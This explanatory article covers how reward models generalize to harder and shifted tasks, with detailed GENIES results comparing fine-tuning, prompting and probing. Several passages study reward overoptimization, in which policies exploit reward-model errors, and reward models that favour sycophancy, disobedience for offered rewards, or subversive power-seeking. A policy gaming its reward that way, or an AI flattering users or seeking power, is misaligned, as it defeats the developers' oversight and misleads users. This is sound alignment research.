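# Testing how reward models generalize to harder and different tasks

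## Reward models, AI judges and distribution shift

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it to score responses people prefer higher than those they reject, then use the scores in place of human judgment because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces. The practice became common in language-model training around 2022, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, and developers may use the scores to train it.

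A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons between responses, then has to score responses that may be quite different. Since 2023, researchers have built tests to measure how accurately reward models score these unfamiliar responses. Understanding the tests requires knowing how reward models produce scores and how developers use them.

### Learning from preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label may come from a paid annotator, a stronger model or an answer key.

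The usual starting point is a pretrained language model. As *RRC* (2026) describes the design, a linear layer maps the network's final hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed from the prompt and response) to a single number, r. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that the first response is preferred to the second is σ of the first response's score minus the second's.

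*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a reward model's scores for three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Between the correct answer and the short wrong one, the gap is 0.01, σ is 0.502 and the loss is 0.688, barely below the 0.693 for a gap of zero. Between the correct answer and the long wrong one, the gap is −0.18, σ is 0.455 and the loss is 0.787. If the correct answer scored 2 points higher than a wrong one, the loss would be 0.127.

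The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 4.48 means nothing on its own. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore advise, in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, treating such scores as rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

### Other sources of a score

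The model just described is a scalar reward model, which gives each response a single number and no written reasoning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but the trained policy still contains an implicit reward. This reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model assigns to a response and the probability the model assigned to it before DPO. Computing the reward therefore requires both models, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes.

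A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to name the better of two responses. Liu and colleagues' survey counts prompted judges as generative reward models, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the two as separate and describes judges without task-specific training as prone to stylistic shortcuts. Judges can also favor whichever response comes first, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders.

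A probe is a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations. It is usually a single direction in activation space, and a response's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Probes are appealing because a network may internally represent a distinction that its ordinary outputs don't reflect.

There is some evidence that written reasoning helps a reward model on data unlike its training data. The survey collects two studies that compare generative and scalar-output models built on the same base. In one, the models picked the best of 32 answers to physics questions outside their training domain, and accuracy was about 64 percent with the scalar-output model and about 73 percent with the generative one. However, each study introduced its own generative model. The extra text also makes scoring slower and more expensive.

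### What optimization does to small errors

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions of responses. Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of responses, although it doesn't change the weights. The conventional measure of that shift is log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 8.0 for N = 8,192.

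Both methods search for high scores, and a high score can be a mistake. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and then optimized against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later declined, which they called overoptimization.

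Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional training data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so harder questions don't explain the limit. Optimization itself shifts the distribution toward responses that were rare among the training pairs.

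A reward model can be accurate on random pairs of responses and still often select flawed ones in best-of-N sampling. Suppose one in every hundred of a policy's responses contains an invented citation, and the reward model gives those responses its top score while ranking all the others perfectly. About 2 percent of random pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, and the model misranks these, so its accuracy is about 98 percent. In best-of-100 sampling, the reward model selects a flawed response whenever at least one sample has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With N = 500, the probability is above 99 percent.

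*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-N weights each response by its reward quantile (the share of the policy's responses that score no higher) raised to the power N − 1. At N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.86, compared with 0.00003 for one at the median. Any undesirable behavior that is overrepresented among the very highest-scoring responses therefore becomes more common as N grows. Similarly, when an AI judge supplies the reward in training, the optimization loop can amplify even small systematic biases, according to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026).

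Many reward model errors do no damage, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward, which makes every score wrong but still ranks all the responses correctly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified policy and find that a wrong score below the policy's current average is usually harmless, because training does not move the policy toward that response. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it.

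Ranking accuracy gives all these errors equal weight. When Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models, the correlation between accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4, even after they adjusted the metric to stop penalizing errors that are probably harmless. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this finding with a theorem. For almost any two accuracy values, a reward model with the first can improve a policy far more slowly than one with the second, even if the first value is higher.

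### Easy labels, hard tasks

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a method is trained on (the source distribution) and the data it is tested or used on (the target distribution). Even mild shifts can reduce accuracy. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which a reward model ranked 72.3 percent of pairs correctly on familiar data, 70.3 percent when the prompts were translated into other languages, and 65.7 percent when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones.

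In those cases the experimenters knew the right answers, but the problem is harder when nobody does. People can reliably judge which of two grocery lists is healthier, but they are much less reliable at judging which of two research plans would do more for AI safety. The second kind of judgment becomes more important as AI systems take on expert work. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, describe the natural response, which is to train the reward model only on examples that people can label with high confidence and rely on it to generalize to the rest.

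*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can directly measure how well a reward model generalizes to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. If developers had reliable labels for the hard task, they could train on those and would not need labels from easier tasks. Training for human approval also makes evaluation harder, because it concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

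### Testing by analogy

Researchers test how reward models generalize using distribution shifts where they know the correct labels. They choose source and target tasks that differ in roughly the way easy and hard tasks do, withhold the target labels during training, and then use them to grade the reward model. Clymer and colleagues compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before flight. If a reward model trained on simple mathematics also ranks answers to university-level problems correctly, there is some reason to expect it to work on even harder problems.

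A similar idea appears in work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, without expert help, and experts or an answer key grade the outcome at the end. On each of the two tasks, one of the five participants did far better than the others (84 percent against 57 percent on a set of exam questions) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded both people from the results because they knew too much to represent overseers who know less than the model.

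Such a test provides stronger evidence the more closely it resembles the real case. Clymer and colleagues call their shifts only loosely analogous, and they acknowledge that their data pair clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, whereas the difference will be less clear in real data. A failure is therefore easier to interpret than a success. If a method fails on a shift people can check, developers have a concrete reason to distrust it on one they cannot, but a method that passes may still fail on a real target that differs in a way nobody tested. Bowkis and colleagues nonetheless recommend experiments of this kind, and suggest using tasks that experts can judge and laypeople cannot, and research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ends.

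### Controlled experiments and benchmarks

Researchers test reward-model generalization in two quite different ways. One is a controlled experiment, in which they train a pretrained model on a source distribution they have chosen and measure its accuracy on a target distribution. Clymer and colleagues did this with 69 distribution shifts they built, the 15 most challenging of which make up GENIES. Under their rules, a method can learn only from source data, can see target examples only one at a time, and can make little use of extra generated data, because such data could blur the difference between source and target. Since the experimenters control the training data, they can compare two methods on the same model and shift and attribute the difference in accuracy to the method.

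A benchmark scores models that other people have already trained. RM-Bench tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore distracting style, and it covers nearly 40 models with up to 340 billion parameters. JudgeBench tests AI judges on hard questions with known answers. Such benchmarks can show that models in actual use make a certain kind of mistake, including models that few research groups could afford to retrain.

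Benchmark scores cannot show how far a reward model has generalized from its training data, because that data is only partly known. One version of Skywork-Reward, for example, was trained on some 26 million preference pairs. A high score may mean that the model has generalized to new material, or that its training pairs included something very similar. RM-Bench takes its mathematics prompts from the MATH dataset, which the survey by Liu and colleagues lists among the training data of at least one reward model, DeepSeek-GRM. A low score may mean that the base model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but the preference data trained it to reward something else. Two finished models also usually differ in base model, size, data and training method, so a gap between their scores cannot be traced to any one of these differences.

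### Chance levels

On a test made of pairs of responses, random guessing gets 50 percent right on average. A scorer well below 50 percent systematically favors the wrong response, so reversing its verdicts would improve its accuracy. On a small test, a small difference from 50 percent may be due to chance. Random guessing on 100 pairs scores between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100, and on 1,000 pairs the range is roughly 47 to 53 percent.

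Some benchmarks instead offer one correct response among N and count a success only if the reward model scores it above all the others. Chance is 1/N, or 25 percent for four responses, so a score of 60 percent is a much stronger result than it is on pairs. In ordinary best-of-N sampling, where several of the N responses may be correct, the baseline is the policy's own success rate. If the policy solves 30 percent of problems on a single try, picking one of its samples at random also solves 30 percent, and a reward model has to beat that to be useful.

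## GENIES: 69 distribution shifts for testing reward models

Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts. Each one pairs a source dataset for tuning the reward model with a target dataset for testing it. Most of their experiments use LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in early 2023. Each tuning set has only about 650 examples.

GENIES aims for the reward model to learn instruction-following, defined as reliably avoiding egregious violations of an instruction under any commonsense reading of it. The paper targets this property rather than helpfulness or harmlessness partly because a developer could obtain those from it, for instance by instructing a system to help users unless their requests are harmful. The definition is also easy to satisfy, and the pairs are so clear-cut that a reward model that has learned instruction-following should have little trouble with most of them.

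The testbed's rules keep it realistic by putting every method in the position of a developer with no trustworthy labels for the target task. A method may see only one target example at a time, partly because the data is so clear-cut. An algorithm with access to the whole target dataset might find that the responses fall into two clusters, and would then only have to work out which cluster was the good one.

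New methods are still possible under these rules. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a later technique that leaves the training data unchanged and uses nothing from the target distribution. During fine-tuning, it uses linear projection to remove directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts.

### The eight categories

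Six of the eight categories contain what Clymer and colleagues call extreme shifts, in which the source and target differ a great deal. The other two contain probing shifts, each of which tests for a particular mistake.

| Category | Type | Example of source data | Example of target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Extreme | Python programming problems | US history questions |
| Quality | Extreme | Programs with one bug, paired with programs with four or more | Better programs, paired with buggy ones |
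| Difficulty | Extreme | Easy Raven matrices (grids of shapes with one missing) | Much harder Raven matrices |
| Pretraining similarity | Extreme | Problems in ordinary Python | Problems in an altered, "counterfactual" Python |
| Encoding | Extreme | Instructions and answers in English | Answers in Spanish |
| Context | Extreme | Mathematics questions | Fiction in which a character is supposed to be good at mathematics |
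| Unwanted personas | Probing | General instructions and exam questions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying them |
| Spurious cues | Probing | Pairs in which the better response is shorter | Pairs in which the better response is longer |

The quality and difficulty categories come closest to the problem that motivates the testbed. For example, a developer who can tell a bad program from a terrible one would like the reward model to tell an excellent program from a good one. GENIES defines difficulty by how many English speakers could evaluate the task, so "hard" tasks need not be very hard. One question in the hard half of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, is about Saturn's largest moon, and the two responses are Titan and Europa. Fewer people can judge these responses than could judge answers to a spelling question, but anyone could look up the answer, and the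 base model can probably answer correctly already.

In the length example, which is a probing shift, the source data support two rules equally well, "prefer the response that follows the instruction" and "prefer the shorter response." A reward model that learned either rule would get every source pair right, so the training loss would not indicate which one it had learned. In the target data, the two rules favor different responses. In another probing shift, the better response in each source pair acquires power or resources harmlessly to get a task done. The target data test whether the reward model also favors subversive ways of seeking power.

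The unwanted-persona shifts mostly test whether a reward model favors responses that show undesirable human traits. Some use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Others test for sycophancy (pandering to the user) or for the misconceptions collected in TruthfulQA. The rule that conflicts with instruction-following in these shifts is something like "prefer what an agreeable, ordinary person would write," though the two agree on most everyday requests.

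Tests without such conflicts can make a method look better than it is. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about earlier evaluations of easy-to-hard training, whose datasets often contained no feature more salient to the model than the truth.

### How the data was made

The testbed draws on 68 datasets. ChatGPT wrote 24 of them in full, with GPT-4 filtering the output, and 11 came unchanged from earlier work. The remaining 33 mix existing and generated text, and in most of those only the rejected responses are generated. For the extreme shifts, Clymer and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to write responses that fail to follow the instruction but are hard to recognize as low quality.

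That recipe may allow a shortcut. If a person wrote the chosen response and ChatGPT wrote the rejected one, a reward model could tell them apart by authorship and ignore the instruction. The same shortcut would work on any target dataset built the same way, which would look like generalization between unrelated tasks.

An undergraduate student checked a sample of 21 to 25 examples from each of seven datasets. The student's choices agreed with the labels 93.8 percent of the time on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 89 to 98 percent. Almost all of the disagreement came from change_my_view, where the task is to guess which of two comments on a Reddit debating forum received more upvotes. The student agreed with the label on 14 of 23 examples in that dataset, or 61 percent. Guessing would score at least that high about one time in five. On the other six datasets, the student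 disagreed with one label out of 141.

The student also marked six examples as faulty. Three were among the 21 programming examples. In one of these, comments in the code pointed out the bugs. A reward model can solve such a pair by reading the comments.

The audit is reassuring about the datasets it covered, but it left out those that produced the most striking failures, such as the ones with rewards for disobedience or requests for wrong answers. Labeling mistakes would be easy to make in those datasets because the correct response would be bad in almost any other setting.

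### Elicitation and differential elicitation

As with benchmark scores, low accuracy on a target dataset may reflect missing knowledge in the base model or a wrong rule learned in tuning. A model pretrained on very little Spanish will misjudge Spanish answers no matter how well it is tuned.

To separate the two, Clymer and colleagues estimate the highest accuracy the base model could reach on the target task. They tune it on up to 650 examples of that task with each of seven methods and take the best result, which they call target-tuned capability. The best method was LoRA for 81 percent of the target datasets. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

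Their first metric is then

elicitation = S / T

where S is accuracy on the target after tuning on the source, and T is target-tuned capability.

The second metric subtracts the accuracy that the base model would have reached without any tuning. For this they use a simple rule, which they call the zero-shot policy: prefer whichever response the untuned model finds more probable per token, given the prompt. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, so the rule amounts to choosing the response with the lower perplexity. Writing Z for the accuracy of this perplexity baseline,

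differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Two results for LLaMA-30B, both after LoRA tuning on Python problems, illustrate the metrics. On TruthfulQA, S was 0.588, Z was 0.407 and T was 0.939, so elicitation is 0.588/0.939, or 0.63, and differential elicitation is (0.588 − 0.407)/0.939, or 0.19. The second target is ARC science questions with an instruction to give a wrong answer. There S was 0.424, Z was 0.184 and T was 0.952, so elicitation is 0.45 and differential elicitation is 0.25.

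The second result has the higher differential elicitation, but its accuracy of 42.4 percent on pairs is worse than guessing. The score is positive only because the baseline is even less accurate, at 18.4 percent. Guessing at random would score (0.5 − 0.184)/0.952, or 0.33, which is higher than the tuned model's score. When a model's preferences are mostly wrong, any change that makes them more random moves accuracy toward 50 percent and so produces a positive score. Differential elicitation measures how much tuning changed the outcome, but it should be read alongside the raw accuracy.

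Ratios cause a different problem when the denominator is small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model. One of their measures is how much of the gap between the weaker model and a ceiling model the new reward model closes. In one case, the new model was 0.82 percentage points more accurate than the weaker model and scored about 1,000 percent, because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the weaker model. Elicitation rarely has this problem because its denominator, target-tuned capability, is close to 1 for most of the 69 shifts.

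### Problems with target-tuned capability

Dividing by T makes sense if T reflects what the base model could already do. Clymer and colleagues found two ways T can be too high.

Tuning on the target can teach the model a new skill. One GENIES task lists clues about the densities of seven materials, such as "F is denser than G," and asks which material is the second densest. After tuning on these puzzles, even the much smaller LLaMA-7B reached 99 percent accuracy on the hard version. GENIES considers this suspiciously good. The puzzles are algorithmically simple, so the network may have developed a small circuit just for them. In that case, T includes a skill the base model never had, and a reward model tuned on other data scores lower for lacking it.

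The target data can also contain cues that reveal the answer. In the sycophancy datasets, the correct answer always goes with particular prompts, so a model tuned on those datasets can score well without learning anything about sycophancy. For some targets, Clymer and colleagues therefore measure T on a "reference" dataset without the telltale prompts. For most targets, the two datasets are the same.

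Elicitation is also hard to interpret. Clymer and colleagues describe it as the share of examples a model classifies correctly, out of those it is capable of classifying correctly. This holds only if every correct verdict reflects a capability, but blind guesses on pairs are correct half the time. A scorer that guesses blindly therefore has an elicitation of at least 50 percent, so the scale effectively starts near 50 percent, and a value such as 53 percent means the model has generalized very little.

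The experiments also depart from the formal definition, which calls for tuning on source and target data together. This guarantees that T is at least as high as S for every method the experimenters have tried. They dropped the source data because including it usually lowered accuracy. Without it, the guarantee no longer holds, and elicitation could in principle exceed 100 percent.

### LLaMA-30B tuned with LoRA

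Clymer and colleagues turned LLaMA-30B into a scalar reward model with a randomly initialized output layer. They tuned it for 100 steps of 32 examples, or about five passes through the source data, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. They stored the weights at four-bit precision to save memory, which they estimate reduced accuracy by about 5 percent.

Results on the extreme shifts were strong, with elicitation averaging 85 percent. The best-known example is the transfer from Python problems to US history, for which Clymer and colleagues give three different figures: 84 percent accuracy in the introduction, 87 percent elicitation in the results section and 90 percent accuracy in an appendix. The first two are consistent if target-tuned capability was about 97 percent. The third is inconsistent with them, but by any of the three figures, the reward model trained on code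 judged history answers well.

The 75 percent figure for the move from easy to hard Raven matrices is similarly ambiguous. The paper reports it as accuracy in an early illustration and as elicitation in the results section. Both can be right only if target-tuned capability was close to 100 percent, which is plausible because LLaMA models did extremely well on these puzzles after direct tuning. Transfer from ordinary Python to the altered version reached 96 percent elicitation.

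Average elicitation on the probing shifts was only 53 percent, although the numbers above, taken alone, suggest that a few hundred examples are enough to make a reward model evaluate instruction-following in general. To check that different source datasets did not explain the difference, Clymer and colleagues took sources from the extreme shifts and tested the tuned models on probing targets. The table below shows six of these combinations, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

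| Source | Target | Accuracy | Perplexity baseline | Target-tuned capability | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | TruthfulQA | 0.588 | 0.407 | 0.939 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Python problems | ARC with wrong answers requested | 0.424 | 0.184 | 0.952 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | Rewards offered for disobedience | 0.456 | 0.483 | 0.919 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
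| US history | Alpaca with unhelpful answers requested | 0.124 | 0.138 | 1.000 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Raven matrices | Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.132 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Raven matrices | Sycophancy (mimicry) | 0.944 | 0.516 | 0.968 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The model tuned on Python, which did well on history, got just over half of the TruthfulQA pairs right. What it learned from code helped it judge history answers but didn't give it a general ability to tell whether a response follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues conclude that these reward models favor personas resembling internet text.

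One experiment in the paper offers rewards for disobedience. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids answering in capital letters, but mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Other versions offer a free personal trainer. Clymer and colleagues write that LLaMA-30B, tuned on a mixture of Alpaca and MMLU exam questions, prefers blatantly disobedient responses here, but their detailed results show only that it chose the disobedient response about as often as the obedient one. Its differential elicitation on this target was 0.02, the same as for random guessing, which puts its accuracy at about 50 percent. That is still a serious failure on pairs with such an obvious answer, especially as the same base model could reach 92 percent with direct tuning.

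The result was more extreme when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. The model tuned on Alpaca and MMLU had a differential elicitation of −0.09 on the ARC questions, compared with 0.36 for guessing. Target-tuned capability was 0.952, so that difference of 0.45 corresponds to about 43 percentage points of accuracy. The model therefore gave the requested wrong answer the higher score only about 7 percent of the time, and otherwise favored the factually correct one. On the length shift, differential elicitation was 0.00 for the tuned model and 0.52 for guessing. If target-tuned capability was near 1 there too, accuracy was close to zero. The model had learned to prefer shorter responses and did so on practically every pair.

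A reward model with 50 percent accuracy has learned something with little bearing on the target, while one with accuracy near zero has learned the wrong rule and applies it consistently. Near-zero accuracy is easier to diagnose from a handful of labeled examples. It is also more dangerous in training, because the reward model would steadily push the policy in the wrong direction.

The choice of source data also had a large effect that would have been hard to predict. On the sycophancy target in the last row of the table, the model tuned on Raven matrices scored 94 percent, while the model tuned on Alpaca and MMLU scored about 40 percent, judging by its differential elicitation. One possible reason is that abstract puzzles contain no agreeable tone for a reward model to learn, while everyday instructions contain plenty. But the Raven model also chose the intuitive wrong answer on 87 percent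 of the Cognitive Reflection Test pairs, so puzzles are not a safer source in general.

### Larger and smaller models

Clymer and colleagues repeated the experiments with three smaller models: OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. On the extreme shifts, larger models generalized better, and accuracy after source tuning rose faster with size than the perplexity baseline's accuracy. On the probing shifts, generalization did not improve with size on average.

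This is roughly what one would expect if the probing failures come from ambiguous training data. A larger model has learned more history and mathematics, which helps when the same qualities make an answer good in both the source and target tasks. But when the source data fit two rules equally well, that extra knowledge does not determine which rule the developers intended.

Small models' results predicted those of large models fairly well. Across the 69 shifts, accuracy after LoRA tuning correlated with LLaMA-30B's accuracy at r = 0.74 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 for the 7-billion one and 0.95 for the 13-billion one. A linear prediction of LLaMA-30B's accuracy would therefore account for 55 percent of the variation between shifts using the 3-billion model and 90 percent using the 13-billion one. The 3-billion model's lower correlation may not be due to size alone, because that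 model, OpenLLaMA-3B, comes from a separate pretraining effort.

Clymer and colleagues hope that methods which improve generalization in small models will also do so in large ones, since safety researchers could then make progress before very capable systems exist. The correlations support this only indirectly. They show that a shift that is hard for a 7-billion-parameter model is usually hard for a 30-billion-parameter model tuned the same way. A researcher choosing between two methods needs to know whether the one that works better on the small model also works better on the large one, which the correlations don't show. The four models also span only a factor of ten in size, as Clymer and colleagues point out, and all are weak by current standards.

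More recent models still lose accuracy when the preference data changes. Le and colleagues used LoRA to train scalar reward models from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on datasets they had not trained on. The study used three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets that developers use in practice. When trained on a weaker model's labels in the most straightforward way, the reward models were on average 1.0 percentage point below a ceiling model on the dataset they were trained on and 6.4 points below it on the others. Only 1.15 points of the 6.4-point gap came from the weak labels, so about 5.2 points would have remained with correct labels.

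This drop is small compared with the collapses on the probing shifts, even though the pairs in real preference data are less clear-cut. But real preference datasets differ from one another in prompts, response styles, annotators and annotation rules all at once, and Le and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these causes. The GENIES pairs are more artificial, but they often isolate one change. When a reward model does well on short correct answers and fails on long ones, the reason is fairly clear.

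### Adding a few target examples

The rules of the testbed forbid training on target data, but Clymer and colleagues also tested the effect of including a little. They replaced 1, 5, 10 or 35 percent of the source examples with target examples and tuned LLaMA-30B again. For most of the shifts they tried, replacing 1 percent, or 6 of the 650 examples, changed the outcome completely. Sycophancy was one of the targets on which accuracy rose dramatically.

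The paper contradicts itself about the length shift. One sentence lists it among the cases in which a few examples transformed the result. According to the next, the model continued to misgeneralize even when the longer response was the better one in 10 percent of its training data, or 65 examples. The second statement is probably correct, because Clymer and colleagues then investigate why this shift was so resistant. They found that the training loss fell almost to zero, so the model had fitted the 65 exceptions too. They suggest that it memorized these exceptions and kept its preference for short responses everywhere else.

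If six examples can redirect a reward model, then labeling a few cases from a hard domain could be very useful, even if each one takes weeks of expert time. The sycophancy result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because correct answers in those datasets correlate with particular prompts, and six examples might teach the model only to recognize those prompts. A better test would train on six examples of one kind of sycophancy and measure accuracy on another. The length result is also a reason for caution, because a developer who watched only the training loss would have wrongly concluded that the added examples had worked.

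### The 15 hardest shifts

LLaMA-30B tuned with LoRA came close to its target-tuned capability on many of the 69 shifts, which left little room for better methods to show an improvement. Clymer and colleagues therefore selected 15 shifts for the GENIES benchmark, aiming for a varied set on which models do not generalize well after standard fine-tuning. Nine are extreme shifts and six are probing shifts, and every category is represented.

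Selecting the 15 shifts for failure lowers the average. LoRA's mean differential elicitation is 0.07 across all the extreme shifts and 0.09 across all the probing shifts, but 0.04 across the 15. A random selection from the two groups would be expected to average between 0.07 and 0.09, so the lower figure reflects how the shifts were picked. An average over the 15 is therefore not a good estimate of performance on a typical shift. A method that matched target-tuned capability on every shift would average about 0.48, the highest possible score on the benchmark.

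The selection also biases comparisons with other methods against LoRA. Some shifts were probably selected because LoRA did unusually badly on them, by chance or because of some peculiarity of the method. Any other method would tend to do somewhat better on those shifts even if it were no better overall. The comparison across all 69 shifts avoids this problem, and the two comparisons are best read together.

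The 15 results are also not fully independent. Eight of them share a source dataset, the mixture of Alpaca and MMLU, so a quirk in that mixture would affect more than half of the benchmark. Another result measures transfer from mathematics to change_my_view, where a human checker agreed with the labels only 61 percent of the time. A low score on that shift is therefore weak evidence about whether a reward model has learned to follow instructions.

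Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only reward models, so the results may not carry over to models that write text. They also note that the benchmark measures average generalization, but because of overoptimization, a reward model used to train a policy would have to generalize well in the worst case too.

They also note that a model could do well on every task in the testbed by imitating human judgment. A method that passes might therefore have taught the reward model to predict what a well-informed person would say, which doesn't help with questions that no person can answer. To test for this, they suggest tasks on which language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text, where the correct answer is always available and human judgment is a poor guide to it.

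## Fine-tuning, prompting and probing compared on GENIES

Most of the GENIES results so far come from LoRA. Clymer and colleagues also tested six other ways of turning the same source examples into a classifier. They concluded that methods which read a model's internal activations generalize better than standard fine-tuning, though the results on individual shifts support a narrower conclusion. If the broader conclusion is right, the training method partly causes the failures on the probing shifts, and developers could avoid some of them without collecting new labels.

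### Fine-tuning and prompting

LoRA adds its small matrices in pairs, B and A, and the network uses W + BA in place of an original weight matrix W. The number of columns in B, known as the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. At the rank of 16 that Le and colleagues used, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, whereas full fine-tuning would adjust all 16.8 million. Gradient descent on the usual preference loss sets A, B and the new output layer. In the GENIES runs, training usually converged within 50 steps and then began to overfit.

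Prompt-tuning changes even less. It leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the instruction, where word embeddings would normally go. Clymer and colleagues cite a hypothesis that prompt-tuning should generalize better than fine-tuning because it is less likely to damage what the network learned in pretraining.

Five-shot prompting involves no training. It uses the perplexity baseline but places five source instructions and their good responses before the target instruction. The prompt includes no rejected responses, so it doesn't directly contrast good responses with bad ones. The examples made almost no difference, and five-shot accuracy correlated strongly with the baseline's accuracy (r > 0.9).

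### Reading a direction from the activations

The other four methods are probes, so they leave the network unchanged.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced Mass Mean Shift in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make a model's answers more truthful. In LLaMA-7B, they trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Many of the classifiers separated true answers from false ones no better than chance, but the best was 83.3 percent accurate. While the model wrote, they took the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted their outputs in the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones.

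GENIES uses the same kind of vector as a classifier:

1. Run every source instruction through the model with each of its responses, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train a logistic classifier on each head's outputs, and keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate on the source data. LLaMA-30B has 3,120 heads.
3. For each of the 48, subtract the average output for bad responses from the average for good ones. The result is that head's direction.
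4. For a target pair, subtract the second response's output from the first's at each head, and take the cosine similarity with the head's direction. If the average over the 48 heads is positive, prefer the first response.

Suppose there is only one head, which outputs two numbers. Two good source responses give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two bad ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). Subtracting the bad average from the good one gives the direction, (3, 1). In a new pair, the first response gives (2, 5) and the second (1, 3), a difference of (1, 2). The cosine similarity between this difference and the direction is (3×1 + 1×2) / (√10 × √5), or about 0.71, so the method prefers the first response.

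Suppose the first number tracks whether a response follows the instruction and the second tracks how short it is. The direction (3, 1) gives weight to both because the good responses in the source data followed instructions better and were shorter. If the first response in another pair follows the instruction better but is much longer, the difference might be (1, −4). The cosine similarity is then about −0.08, and the method picks the wrong response. If the first response were only somewhat longer, with a difference of (1, −2), the method would pick the right one.

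A mean difference weights each feature by how much the two groups differ on it. Gradient descent isn't restricted to that weighting, so if length alone separates every source pair, it can drive the loss to zero using almost only length. This may be why the two methods behave so differently on the length shift, though GENIES does not test this explanation.

Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023). According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the original method prompts a model with a question about how much of some concept a text contains, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations for contrasting texts differ most. Clymer and colleagues used a difference of means instead, and they read the whole hidden state at 16 selected layers rather than the outputs of separate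 heads. They tried two prompts. The first contained only the instruction and the response, as in Mass Mean Shift. In the second, they asked the model to consider how far the responder had followed the instruction, and they read the activations at the end of the words "followed the instruction."

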